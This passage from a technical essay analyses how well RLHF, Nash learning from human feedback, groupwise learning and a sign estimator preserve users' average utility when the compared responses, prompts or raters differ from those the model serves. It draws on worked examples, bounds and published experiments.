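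How much this helps depends on how many features of a response users care about. If tone, length and formatting all affect their utility, there are many more types, and a model with a distinctive style may produce some of them thousands of times as often as the reference policy. A gap in ability has the same effect. If one model solves a problem 90% of the time and the other once in 10,000 attempts, the log ratio for correct solutions is 9.1. That is large but far below 1,200, which supports the view that the worst entries in the table cannot be reached for most prompts.

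A developer could estimate the mismatch by sampling responses from both models, sorting them into rough types and comparing how often each type appears. This doesn't require the other model's token probabilities, which outside developers often can't see, but rare types would need large samples. The estimate would also depend on how finely the developer divides the types.

### Sampling from the model itself

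Sampling the compared responses from the reference policy removes nearly all of the mismatch, though perhaps not all in practice. Developers often sample responses with one piece of software and train with another, and the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, so even a model's own responses can have a log ratio that is not exactly zero. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that these discrepancies have a heavy upper tail. The average of e^ε, where ε is the discrepancy for a token, is about 7, but the average of e^(2ε) is about 9 million, so a few tokens must account for most of the second average. Small numerical errors are unlikely to change how often a model produces each type of response, so they probably matter less for distortion than for the stability of training, which is what that paper studies.

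A different problem arises as training moves the policy away from π_ref and its responses become less like those that raters compared. According to *Ultra-DPO* (2026), RLHF then relies on the reward model for responses increasingly outside its training data, where its estimates are biased. The distortion bounds leave out this bias because they assume unlimited comparisons and a finite list of responses, so each response's reward equals its best-fit value. In a real network, the bias is a reason to collect new comparisons of the current policy's responses.

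Fresh comparisons create a response mismatch of their own if the developer still measures divergence from the original model. After penalised training, the log ratio between the current policy and π_ref is r(x)/λ minus a constant, and it can be at most

(highest reward − lowest reward)/λ.

With rewards that span 5 units and λ = 0.1, B could be as large as 50. It is at least the KL divergence the policy has already used, since that is the average log ratio over its own responses. A policy that has moved 10 nats from the original model therefore supplies comparisons with B of at least 10. (Clipping the rewards to a narrower range lowers the upper limit.)

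The alternative is to make the current policy the new reference at the start of each round. Then μ and π_ref match again, and the O(β) result applies to that round. But each guarantee is relative to that round's starting policy, so a good guarantee for one round does not ensure a good result after several. By the earlier argument, one matched round can reduce average utility by a factor of at most F(β), which is 2.35 at β = 4.6. Over three rounds, the bound grows to a factor of about 13. Nothing shows that a real population would lose this much every round, and later comparisons may well correct earlier mistakes.

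In their coffee and blue-sky experiments, Brodkey and colleagues compared two ways of choosing pairs of responses. One paired a response from the current policy with a random alternative. The other made all pairs equally likely, which matches their uniform reference policy. The policies came from their own method, which serves different policies to overlapping groups of users, and they measured distortion in the group that fared worst. Compared with uniform sampling, sampling from the current policy lowered this distortion from 1.091 to 1.080 for the coffees and from 1.099 to 1.070 for the answers about the sky. In the blue-sky experiment, it needed 674 comparisons, about half the total, to do as well as uniform sampling did with all of them.

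These improvements are small, but they came from moving μ away from π_ref. This was harmless because the method divides by the probability of each pair, as a leaderboard can. The choice of pairs then affects only the noise, so it makes sense to choose mostly responses that the policy is likely to give. Ordinary reward fitting does not make this correction, so the result does not carry over to RLHF.

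### Is RLHF a decent utilitarian method?

Oko and colleagues call RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner" in their paper's subtitle, and in their lay summary they describe the loss under mismatch as "relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme". Both descriptions are fair for a developer who samples comparisons from the reference policy. They can expect a loss of the same order as the best method's for any population that fits the model, so replacing RLHF would improve the worst case by at most a constant factor.

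The label "decent" is harder to accept for a developer who trains on another model's responses. Replacing an exponential rate with a linear one matters most when β is large. At β = 4.6, e^β is about 100, and a mismatch of B = 30 makes βB larger than that. We cannot calculate the actual loss without the hidden constants, but at realistic levels of noise the size of B seems to matter more than whether the bound is exponential in β. If the relevant B, measured over types of response, is usually between 1 and 10, "decent" is about right. If users are so sensitive to style that B is 30 or more, the theorem offers them little protection.

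The theorem also assumes unlimited comparisons, so it doesn't account for how many the developer needs, which grows with the density ratio rather than its logarithm. Suppose the reference policy produces some response half the time, but that response makes up only one in 20,000 of the responses raters see. The log ratio is only 9.2, but the developer needs 10,000 times as many comparisons to measure that response as precisely as if raters had seen the reference policy's own output.

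A similar exponential factor appears in *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026), which studies a learner that keeps sampling from its current KL-regularised policy, with a single Bradley-Terry reward that everyone shares. The learner's total shortfall grows at most polylogarithmically with the number of rounds T, but the bound contains the factor e^(2η), where η is the inverse of the KL penalty. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a penalty of 0.1, that factor is about 500 million. The bound may be far too pessimistic, but if it is roughly accurate, the shortage of data would hurt users long before the limit that the distortion theorems describe.

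For a developer with a fixed budget for raters, both considerations favour comparisons of the reference policy's own responses. The one good reason to include other responses is that the reference policy may almost never produce what some users want. Comparisons that include those responses can reveal that users want them, and a B of 3 or 4 may be acceptable in exchange. A dataset made up almost entirely of such responses is harder to justify, because most of what it measures lies beyond the KL budget.

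## When the people who compare responses are not the people served

The bounds so far, including those of Gölz and colleagues, assume that the raters are a random sample of the users. If the raters come from a different population D′, the bounds guarantee good average utility only for people like the raters.

When raters don't represent the users, there is no limit to the factor by which RLHF can reduce users' average utility. Suppose half the users get a utility of 1 from response a and 0 from b, while the other half get 0 from a and a small utility ε from b. If the developer recruits raters only from the second half, b wins slightly more than half of the comparisons and gets the higher reward. With a reference policy that produces a and b equally often and a KL budget of log 2, RLHF always produces b. Users then get an average utility of ε/2, whereas always producing a would have given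 them 1/2. The ratio is 1/ε, which is 100 at ε = 0.01 and grows without limit as ε approaches 0.

For the raters, b is the best response, so the distortion on D′ is exactly 1. The ratio does not depend on β, so noisier choices do not lower it. A better method doesn't help either. Suppose there are m responses, the raters find all of them worthless, and the missing half of the users love just one. Every comparison is then a coin flip, as in the earlier example, so no method can tell which response those users love, and none can guarantee a ratio below m.

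A small KL budget limits the damage. In the two-response example, a budget of 0.19 keeps the probability of a at 20% or more, so the ratio cannot exceed 4. If 5% of users have no raters like them and the raters are a fair sample of everyone else, the omission adds at most 0.05 to the absolute loss in average utility. The ratio can still be large, because the achievable average may be small. For example, the ratio is 53 when 5% of users are in the group that loves a and ε = 0.001.

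### When the raters include every type of user

The ratio can be bounded if the raters include everyone to some degree. The bound below is derived here in a few lines and is not a published theorem.

Two people are of the same type if they get the same utility from every response. Suppose that each type's share of the raters is between 1/R and R times its share of the users. Since utilities are never negative, the average utility of any policy among raters, U_D′, is also within a factor of R of its average among users, U_D. Let π be the policy that a method learns from the raters, π\* the best policy for users within the KL budget, and K the method's distortion on the raters. Then

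U_D(π\*) ≤ R · U_D′(π\*) ≤ RK · U_D′(π) ≤ R²K · U_D(π).

The first and last steps switch between the populations, and the middle step applies the definition of distortion, so the distortion on users is at most R²K.

With R = 2, the bound is four times as large as without a rater mismatch. At β = 4.6, the best possible method guarantees the raters 43% of the achievable average utility but the users only 11%. For RLHF without a binding budget, the guarantee falls from 18% to 4.5%.

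The factor of 4 is not just the result of a crude proof, as this example with R = 2 shows.

| Type | Share of raters | Share of users | Utility from a | Utility from b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers a | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 0 |
| Prefers b | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0.51 |

Average utility among raters is slightly higher for b (0.34) than for a (0.33), but among users it is 0.67 for a and only 0.17 for b, a ratio of 3.9. Even a method that knew every rater's exact utilities would choose b. At β = 4.6, b wins 61% of the raters' comparisons but would win only 31% of the users'.

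If the limits on over- and under-representation differ, their product replaces R². For example, if no type is more than 1.2 times too common or 3 times too rare among the raters, the factor is 1.2 × 3 = 3.6.

R depends on utilities, not demographics. A pool of only young people has an R of 1 for any prompt where age makes no difference to what people want. A pool that matches the census exactly can still have a large R if paid raters want different things from other people of the same age and sex.

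### What reweighting can fix

A developer who knows the make-up of both populations can correct for the difference as pollsters do, by weighting each comparison. The weight is the share of users who belong to the rater's group, divided by the share of raters who do. If the raters in each group are a random sample of the users in that group, the weighted fit converges to the reward that the users' own comparisons would have produced.

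Reweighting works only if the developer has recorded which group each rater belongs to. Otherwise, nobody knows which comparisons need more weight. It also needs raters from every group because, as on a leaderboard, weights cannot make up for missing comparisons. Brodkey and colleagues need much the same for their guarantees for individual groups. They draw their training users from the population served, and their error bound for a group grows without limit as that group's share approaches zero.

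Large weights add noise here too. If a group makes up 2% of the raters and 20% of the users, each of its comparisons gets a weight of ten. The weighted data are then about as informative as an unweighted sample 38% of the size.

The developer also has to choose the right target population. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) adjusts its ranking of language models to match US and UK census data. That is sensible for a public ranking, but the users of a coding assistant or a homework app do not resemble the general population.

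### Shifts in prompts and policies

The prompts that raters see can also differ from the prompts users send, even when the raters and the users are the same people. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* distinguishes this mismatch in prompts from the mismatch between the trained policy's responses and the responses in the reward model's training data.

The analysis assumes one target reward r\*, between 0 and 1, which the reward model tries to approximate. The reward model's mistakes on its own training data have a mean square of L. In use, its average error is at most C√L, where C measures how far the new prompts and responses differ from the training data. C is in turn at most C_prompt · C_pol. Write ρ for the distribution of prompts in use and ρ_lab for that of the labelled prompts q. Then

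C_prompt = √(Σ_q ρ_lab(q) · (ρ(q)/ρ_lab(q))²),

and C_pol is the largest value, over all labelled prompts, of

√(Σ_x π_ref(x) · (π(x)/π_ref(x))²).

Both coefficients equal 1 when nothing has shifted. If coding questions make up 10% of the labelled prompts but half of those in use, C_prompt is 1.7. If the trained policy always gives a response that the reference policy produces 1% of the time, C_pol is 10. With a typical error of 0.03 on the training data, the bound on the average error in use is then 0.5, which is half the scale.

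C_pol grows because training moves the policy away from π_ref. It does not measure response mismatch, since the analysis assumes that the labelled responses come from π_ref. A policy with a KL divergence of t from π_ref has a C_pol of at least e^(t/2), so the bound that depends on C_pol weakens exponentially as the policy uses more of its KL budget.

The full bound also includes the sampling and clipping errors mentioned earlier. More test prompts and responses reduce the sampling error but not the clipping error, which is at most λ times the average amount that clipping removes from the log ratio in the KL penalty. Developers accept this error to keep rare responses from destabilising training. (Oko and colleagues clip rewards, which is a different operation.)

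These errors cannot be read as distortion, because the bound limits the gap between a policy's measured and true scores, whereas distortion is a ratio between two policies' scores. Even if we turned the bound into a limit on the shortfall from the best policy, it would limit a difference, and the same difference can give very different ratios. A shortfall of 0.02 gives a ratio of about 1.02 if the best policy scores 1, but a ratio of 3 if it scores 0.03.

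The single target reward also hides the rater mismatch. If we define r\* as the raters' utility in the opening example, the reward model could be perfect while users lose almost everything. If we instead define r\* as the users' average utility, the entire problem is inside L, which the developer cannot measure because doing so requires knowing what the missing users want. C_prompt would be 1 and C_pol at most 1.4, so neither would indicate a problem.

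### Feedback that is biased on some prompts

Raters may resemble users on most prompts and differ on only a few. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, studies feedback that is biased on a fraction α of prompts. A developer collects up to n comparisons and has to work out which of two possible worlds is the real one. The rewards in the two worlds differ only on the affected prompts, where choosing the policy for the wrong world costs γ on average over all prompts. On the other prompts, every comparison is a coin flip. On the affected prompts, the better response wins with probability 1/2 + δ in one world and 1/2 − δ in the other. Gaikwad's lower bound on the expected loss in the worse of the two worlds is

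(γ/4) · exp(−nακ), where κ = 4δ · atanh(2δ).

The prompts have to be independent draws, but the developer may choose which comparisons to request in light of earlier answers.

Taken literally, these assumptions make the problem worse than the bound suggests. Suppose there are two responses, a and b. In the first world a is better and wins with probability 1/2 + δ. In the second world b is better but wins with probability only 1/2 − δ, so a again wins with probability 1/2 + δ. The data have the same distribution in both worlds, so no number of comparisons can distinguish them. If the stakes are the same in both, the loss in at least one of them is γ/2 or more, however large n is.

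The proof instead assumes that a wins with probability 1/2 + δ in the first world and 1/2 − δ in the second. The better response then wins more often in both worlds, so the feedback is weak but not misleading, and the bound reflects the ordinary difficulty of detecting a weak signal. With α = 5% and δ = 0.1, the bound falls to 0.4% of γ after 1,000 comparisons.

Gaikwad also shows that a developer who can recognise the affected prompts needs at most about (1/(2αδ²)) · log(γ/η) comparisons, on average, to bring the loss down to η. With the same numbers, the bound for reducing the loss to 1% of γ is about 4,600 comparisons. This result also holds only under the second assumption. If raters lean the wrong way, the developer must also know that the majority is wrong on the affected prompts, and only the users can supply that information.

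The literal version is the one that resembles a rater mismatch. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so γ cannot exceed α, which limits the average loss of reward. A bias on 5% of prompts lowers the average reward by at most 0.05, but someone who mostly sends those prompts could lose nearly all of the reward.

Ordinary testing does not reveal such a bias. Developers usually check a reward model against comparisons they held back from training. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that if these comparisons come from the same raters, they cannot reveal a bias that all the raters share. The paper's concern is that raters' psychological state, which working conditions may affect, changes their choices. If so, D′ could differ from D even if the raters were a random sample of users, because people may judge differently at work than when they use the product. The paper calls the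 size of this effect unknown.

### Who the raters are

Companies publish little about their raters. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists "Who is completing the data?" among its open questions and describes industrial practice as closed. Open datasets provide better information. The table uses figures from Zhang and colleagues, who compare their Community Alignment dataset with an older Anthropic dataset and the one introduced in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024).

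| Dataset | Raters | Comparisons | Comparisons per rater | Separates the data by rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 115 | 169,352 | 1,473 | No |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 27,172 | 18 | Yes |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 233,319 | 65 | Yes |

For rater mismatch, the number of people matters more than the number of comparisons. If 1% of users are of some type, a random sample of 115 users has a 31% chance of including none of them, and a sample of 40, the size of InstructGPT's contractor pool, has a 67% chance. Collecting more comparisons from each rater would not change these chances.

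Real rater pools are not random samples either. PRISM includes people born in 75 countries, but it skews white, Western and educated, and all its participants speak English. In Community Alignment, 2,215 of the 3,603 raters belong to subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity in five countries.

### How much groups disagree

Petrova and colleagues recruited 23,404 paid participants in the US and UK through Prolific. Each participant talked to two anonymous models at once and then chose between them. The researchers compared 28 models this way and recruited separately for 22 groups, each defined by country and by age, ethnicity or politics. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among Britons aged 55 and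 over. A developer who asked only young Americans would have picked it over Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came first overall.

But ranks can exaggerate differences in utility. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a model could move several places without users noticing much.

*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) finds that groups of voters on LMArena often have opposite preferences between the same two models. It also analyses votes from Petrova and colleagues' leaderboard, where one ethnic group cast only 1,392 votes on 15 models. That is about 13 votes per pair of models, so chance alone would often make the group appear to disagree with the others.

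People also judge individual responses differently. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, asked 1,095 people in the US and Germany to rate responses to prompts about gender. Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. These percentages come from a regression on five-point ratings, so they probably describe odds rather than points on the scale. People within each group also disagreed considerably. Their agreement on toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Even in a demographically balanced pool, therefore, the tastes represented depend heavily on which individuals happen to be recruited.

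The preference data also depend on which raters the developer keeps. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed the most inconsistent raters from existing datasets. This reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by more than 13 points out of 100. Removing these raters brings D′ closer to D if they were answering carelessly, but excludes people the model is supposed to serve if they had real but weak preferences. The developer cannot tell the two cases apart from a single comparison, because a careless rater and an indifferent user both choose at random.

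Current models seem to reflect some people's preferences much better than others'. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person chose among four responses to each of 20 everyday prompts. The researchers scored the choices on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from security to self-expression. They scored 21 models on the same scales and found that the models' English responses matched only 41% of people's preferences. The rater pools may have contributed to this mismatch, but so may the pretraining data or the companies' own policies.

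### What a different rater pool does to the model

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* proves that the RLHF model gives each person the same expected utility as a procedure that picks a random rater for every question and follows that rater's choice. The proof assumes that utilities are linear in known features and that the labelled questions follow the same distribution as those in use. Under that procedure, a group that supplies 10% of the labels on every question decides 10% of the outcomes. Small changes in the rater pool therefore lead to small changes in the model.

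This holds for a model whose choices are as random as the raters'. A policy with a large KL budget concentrates on the response with the highest reward, so a modest change in the pool of raters can reverse its behaviour. In the earlier example with R = 2, replacing the raters with users lowers b's win rate from 61% to 31%, but RLHF's probability of producing b falls from 1 to 0.

To test the effect, Ali and colleagues took equal numbers of ratings from two groups at a time, used DPO to train separate copies of seven small models on each group's ratings, and had GPT-4o-mini score the results. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings. The gap between models trained on white and Black participants' ratings was 4.6 points. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by 3.5 points.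 All three differences were statistically significant.

How the researchers combined the ratings mattered more. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 24.2 points, while taking a majority vote reduced it by 15.8. The experiment also does not show whether anyone was worse off, or whether conservatives would prefer the model trained on conservatives' ratings, because a judge model scored the responses rather than the raters.

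The PRISM researchers came closer to measuring the loss to users. They drew small panels from their US and UK participants, let each panel choose the model it rated highest out of 21, and calculated how highly other people had rated that model. Smaller panels chose poor models more often. Panels drawn from a single group tended to choose worse models for people outside it. In the US, for instance, panels of 100 men chose worse models for the population as a whole than representative panels of the same size did.

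Panels of 100 white Americans were an exception. The population as a whole rated the models they chose higher on average than those chosen by representative panels, but non-white participants rated them lower. With unlimited data, a representative panel would always find the model with the highest average rating, so no other panel could do better. With only 100 people, a more uniform panel may identify the majority's favourite more reliably. A developer who judged the panels by average rating alone would therefore prefer the all-white ones.

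## Methods that keep the loss small under mismatch

The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that distortion depends on what a developer asks people, how the developer combines their answers, and which policies the model may follow. Changing any of these can reduce the loss. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) uses the same comparisons as RLHF but combines them differently, and its guarantee does not weaken when the compared responses differ from the model's own. Other methods serve different policies to different groups, assume more about how users' utilities vary, or ask raters for more than one answer. Like the earlier bounds, their guarantees assume that the raters are a random sample of the users.

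### Nash learning as a game

NLHF, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2024, does not fit a reward. The developer estimates, for each pair of responses, how often one beats the other, then looks for a policy that no other policy within the KL budget beats. Gölz and colleagues analyse this as a game in which two players each choose a policy from the KL ball, the set of policies within the budget. Each policy produces a response, and a random user picks one of the two. Let p(π ≻ π′) be the probability that a response from π beats one from π′, counting identical responses as half a win. The first player's payoff is p(π ≻ π′) − 1/2, and the second player's is the negative of that.

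The payoff is linear in each policy, and the KL ball is closed, bounded and convex, so the game has a value v by von Neumann's minimax theorem. This means the first player can secure an expected payoff of at least v, and the second can keep it from exceeding v. Since the players have the same options and one's gain is the other's loss, swapping their roles turns v into −v, so v must be zero.

NLHF returns a policy π_N that secures this value, so p(π_N ≻ π) ≥ 1/2 for every π in the ball. One of these possible opponents is π\*, the policy with the highest average utility within the budget. The developer does not know which policy that is, but π_N wins at least half the time against it too. Averaging the linearisation lemma over the responses of both policies gives

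0 ≤ p(π_N ≻ π\*) − 1/2 ≤ β(U(π_N)/4 − ℓU(π\*)),

and so U(π\*) ≤ F(β)U(π_N). The distortion of NLHF is at most F(β) for every population, reference policy and budget, which is the best possible guarantee from one comparison per user.

This proof uses the lemma only once, not twice as in the RLHF proof, because NLHF in effect compares its policy directly with the best one.

The guarantee also holds with a KL penalty because, as with RLHF, a policy that solves the penalised game also solves the game with a KL budget equal to that policy's divergence.

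NLHF does much better than RLHF in the earlier example, where β = 10 and the model almost never produces the excellent response c. RLHF chose b over a, which left users with 1/220 of the achievable average utility. NLHF uses the direct comparison, in which a beats b 73% of the time. With a budget of log 2 and c out of reach, it produces a, the best response available.

When preferences form a cycle, NLHF mixes several responses. In the chain of four responses at β = 5, response 2 beats response 1, response 3 beats response 2, and response 1 beats response 3. If the budget allows any policy, NLHF produces these three about 32%, 56% and 13% of the time and never produces response 4. Users get 98% of the best possible average utility. RLHF fitted to comparisons between neighbours always produces response 4, which gives users 80% of it.

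NLHF does not always improve on RLHF. In the earlier example where 70% of users mildly prefer a and 30% strongly prefer b, both methods always produce a and have a distortion of 2.1.

### What happens to the comparison distribution

The proof does not use μ. With unlimited data, the developer learns the win rate of every pair exactly, however rarely that pair appears in the data. Unlike RLHF, NLHF estimates each pair's win rate separately, so it never has to fit one pair less well to fit another better.

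Shirali and colleagues tested this on real opinions, using 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys and estimating how much different groups of respondents valued each answer. They checked whether changing the frequency of each answer among the opponents could change the Borda ranking, which is the order of RLHF's rewards. It could for 306 questions, about one in five, and for 136 of these the top answer changed. For half of the 306, moving about 23% of the probability between answers was enough. None of these changes would affect NLHF with unlimited data.

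With limited data, μ matters again. Let μ_min be the share of the rarest response in the comparisons. For n users who each make one comparison among m responses, Gölz and colleagues prove that NLHF's average utility is at least U(π\*)/F(β) minus an error whose leading term is of order

(1/(β μ_min)) · √(log(mn)/n).

The error depends on μ_min because two rare responses are seldom compared with each other. In the β = 10 example, c has to be about 3,100 times as common as a or b for RLHF to go wrong. Only one comparison in 4.8 million is then between a and b. Twenty such comparisons would usually be enough to show that a is ahead, but collecting them would take nearly 100 million comparisons in total, compared with 90 if all three responses were equally common.

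Asking each user about more pairs fills the gaps faster, but it cannot bring the error bound below order 1/√n, because the developer still sees only n people's preferences.

NLHF's guarantee also holds when the developer chooses responses as pairs instead of drawing them independently, as long as every pair has some chance of appearing. RLHF's distortion can be unbounded in that setting.

The proof requires only that the set of allowed policies be closed and convex, where convex means that any mixture of two allowed policies is also allowed. The limit on distance from the reference policy therefore need not use KL divergence, and Gölz and colleagues mention χ² divergence as an alternative. A developer could also cap the probability of certain responses, or combine several such limits. The policies that one neural network can represent may not form a convex set, but a developer can mix two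 saved models by choosing one at random for each request.

### What Nash learning costs

A reward assigns one number to each response, while NLHF needs a win rate for each pair. 1,000 possible responses would require 499,500 win rates, and a language model has far more possible responses than that. In practice, the developer trains a preference model that takes two responses and estimates the probability that one beats the other. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that such a model can represent cycles, which a single reward cannot. But the preference model must also estimate win rates for pairs that nobody compared, and the theorem doesn't cover errors in those estimates.

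Training is also harder. RLHF maximises a fixed reward, whereas both players in NLHF optimise at the same time, so each policy's objective changes as the other does. An approximate solution is still useful, because if no policy within the budget beats the trained one by more than a margin ε (the chance of winning minus the chance of losing), average utility is at least U(π\*)/F(β) − 2ε/β. At β = 4.6, if no rival beats the trained policy more than 51% of the time, the approximation lowers the guaranteed average utility by at most 0.009. A developer can't fully confirm this condition by testing, because it covers every policy within the budget and only some of them can be tested.

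NLHF is as vulnerable to a rater mismatch as RLHF. Even when the raters are representative, the guarantee covers only the average user, so a group of users can get almost nothing from a policy that does well overall.

### A guarantee for every group

Many chatbots can use account settings, custom instructions or earlier conversations to respond differently to different people. Brodkey and colleagues use this information to extend NLHF's guarantee to groups that the developer names in advance. Their method, groupwise learning from human feedback (GLHF), needs one comparison per user and a record of each user's groups. Each group's benchmark is the best single policy for that group within the KL budget.

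If no user belonged to more than one group, the developer could run NLHF separately for each group. When groups overlap, a woman over 45 may belong to one group for women and another for people over 45, but she can receive only one policy. Training a separate policy for every combination of groups would solve this, but ten groups can produce about 1,000 combinations, many with very few raters.

GLHF instead keeps one policy per group, called a specialist, and gives each specialist a weight. When a user arrives, the current policy is a weighted average of the specialists for that user's groups. The user compares two responses, and each of those specialists shifts probability from the rejected response to the preferred one while staying within the KL budget. A specialist gains weight if the comparison suggests that it would beat the current policy, and loses weight if the comparison suggests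 that it would lose. After training, the model serves each user the average, over all rounds, of the policies it would have used for them.

This works because the total weight of the specialists stays nearly constant. A specialist that kept beating the current policy on its own group would keep gaining weight and raise the total, so no specialist can do this for long. Each specialist's updates also prevent any fixed policy from beating it by much. Together, these facts limit how far any fixed policy can beat GLHF within a group.

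Let T be the number of users in training, K the number of groups and p_k the share of users in group k. With probability at least 1 − δ, no single policy within the budget beats GLHF in any group k by a margin of more than

8√(RH/(T p_k)) + 8RH/(T p_k).

Here H is the budget τ plus terms that grow only logarithmically with K and 1/δ, and even more slowly with T. R is m(m − 1)/2 if all pairs are equally likely, and m − 1 if one response in each pair comes from the current policy. As T grows, the margin goes to zero and the linearisation lemma gives the factor F(β) in every group at once. If group membership carries no information about preferences, no method can guarantee a better factor.

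The guarantee is much stronger for a well-chosen group, because its members have similar preferences. If all members share a favourite response and the policy can produce it every time within the budget, the group's distortion approaches 1.

A policy can have low distortion in every group but higher distortion in the whole population. Brodkey and colleagues give an example with three equally common types of user who all want the same response. One group contains types 1 and 2, and the other contains types 2 and 3. A policy that serves only type 2 well has a distortion of 2 in each group but 3 in the whole population, because type 2 makes up half of each group but only a third of the population. Adding a group that contains everyone extends the guarantee to the whole population.

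Groups that do not overlap also give some protection against a rater mismatch. Suppose young people are overrepresented among the raters, but the young raters are a random sample of young users and the older raters of older users. With unlimited data, the factor F(β) holds within each group whatever its share of the raters. It therefore holds for any mix of the two groups, so the developer doesn't need to reweight the comparisons. Separating the groups doesn't help if the raters within a group don't represent the users in it.

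### Coffee and the blue sky

Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF in the earlier coffee and blue-sky experiments. The coffee ratings came from the Great American Coffee Taste Test. They set aside data from 375 people for choosing groups, which left 3,369 people who had each rated four coffees from 1 to 5. The six groups were everyone, people aged 45 and over, women, people with little or moderate coffee expertise, parents, and people who work from home. Each person in the training data supplied one noiseless comparison, the reference policy was uniform, and the KL budget was 0.5. The researchers trained on nine tenths of the people, measured average utility on the rest, and repeated this with many splits.

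In the blue-sky experiment, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the six answers while playing 16 personas that differed in age, education, technical background and preferred writing style. Two of the answers were wrong. The researchers combined the ratings into 1,497 artificial respondents and again formed six overlapping groups.

The table shows distortion in the group that fared worst, averaged over the test runs.

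| Policy | Coffee | Blue sky |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF with everyone in one group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| NLHF | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Untrained uniform policy | 1.12 | 1.74 |

The improvement comes almost entirely from treating groups differently, since the same algorithm without groups does about as well as NLHF. Noise in the choices made little difference. With Bradley-Terry choices at β = 4, the figures for coffee were 1.09 with GLHF and 1.27 with NLHF, and those for the sky were 1.06 with GLHF and 1.32 with NLHF.

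NLHF met its guarantee for coffee drinkers as a whole. Its distortion was 1.005, within half a percent of the best single policy. It did badly for older people, women and people with less coffee expertise, whose preferences ran against the majority's. Its poor results for these groups are also why the untrained policy beat it on coffee. The researchers had chosen the groups partly because their preferences differed from the average, so the gap between GLHF and NLHF is probably larger than it would be for randomly chosen groups. On the sky question, by contrast, the uniform policy did worst because it gave the wrong answers a third of the probability.

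GLHF did far better than its theory guarantees at this scale. With about 3,000 training users and 95% confidence, the upper limit on the margin by which a rival could beat GLHF is 0.85 among all coffee drinkers. For people over 45, the limit exceeds 1, the largest margin possible. Lowering the limit to 0.1 would take about 190,000 users for the whole population and 1.35 million for the older group.

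These experiments are an easy test because they involve so few responses. Four coffees make only six pairs, so when all pairs were equally likely, each came up about 500 times. A language model almost never produces the same long response twice, so a developer would have to predict nearly every win rate from comparisons of other responses. Each experiment also used a single question, so neither tests whether a policy learned on some prompts serves the same groups well on others. The small KL budget kept every policy from producing any one coffee more than about 73% of the time, or any one answer about the sky more than about 61% of the time.

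Neither experiment included RLHF or a substantial response mismatch, so they do not test whether NLHF loses less than RLHF under such a mismatch. The ratings in the sky experiment are also only one model's simulation of how different people would rate answers. The researchers combined these ratings in a way that removes any link between one simulated person's ratings of different answers, except what the persona explains.

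### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues keep the single reward but change how the developer fits it. RLHF's loss depends on how confidently the reward predicts each choice. The sign estimator instead selects the reward that ranks the chosen response higher in the most comparisons, regardless of confidence.

It recovers the right ranking if users' utilities are symmetric around the average. This means that for every type of user, there is an equally common type whose utilities differ from the average by the same amounts in the opposite directions. Economists often assume normally distributed tastes, which have this property.

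Let t be the average utility of x minus that of y, multiplied by β. Each user's scaled utility difference is t plus a deviation e, so the share of users who pick x is the average of σ(t + e). Symmetry makes deviations e and −e equally common, and σ(e) + σ(−e) = 1, so x is chosen half the time when t = 0. Raising t raises every user's probability of choosing x. Response x therefore wins a majority exactly when its average utility is higher, and a reward that ranks responses by average utility agrees with the majority on every pair. With unlimited data, no reward can agree with a larger share of choices, whatever the distribution of compared pairs.

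The symmetry has to hold for all of a user's utilities jointly. Suppose three equally common types get utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0 from x, and 0.5, 0 and 1 from y. Each response's utilities are symmetric when taken separately, and both average 0.5. But two of the three types prefer x, so at β = 10 it wins 66% of comparisons. It would still win most comparisons if its average utility were slightly lower than y's.

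A correct ranking is enough when the policy can always produce the top response. When the KL budget binds, finding the best policy also requires knowing how much better one response is than another. Aouad and colleagues show that the sign estimator recovers this information too, up to a scale factor, if utilities are linear in known features and the compared pairs include small differences in every direction. The scale factor does not affect which policy is best within a budget, so under these conditions the distortion is exactly 1 with unlimited data.

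The assumption rules out the situation that causes most of the loss in the earlier examples, where a small group cares a lot and a large group cares a little. In the 70/30 population above, the sign estimator picks a, as RLHF and NLHF do. It also makes the same mistake as RLHF when nearly all comparisons are between neighbours in the chain of responses.

With n comparisons, the sign estimator's error shrinks as n^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many comparisons instead of the usual four. The estimator also requires finding the reward that agrees with the most choices, which is NP-hard in general. Aouad and colleagues therefore replace the yes-or-no count of agreements with a smooth curve and make it steeper during training. The standard logistic loss would be easier to use, but it would bring back RLHF's estimate.

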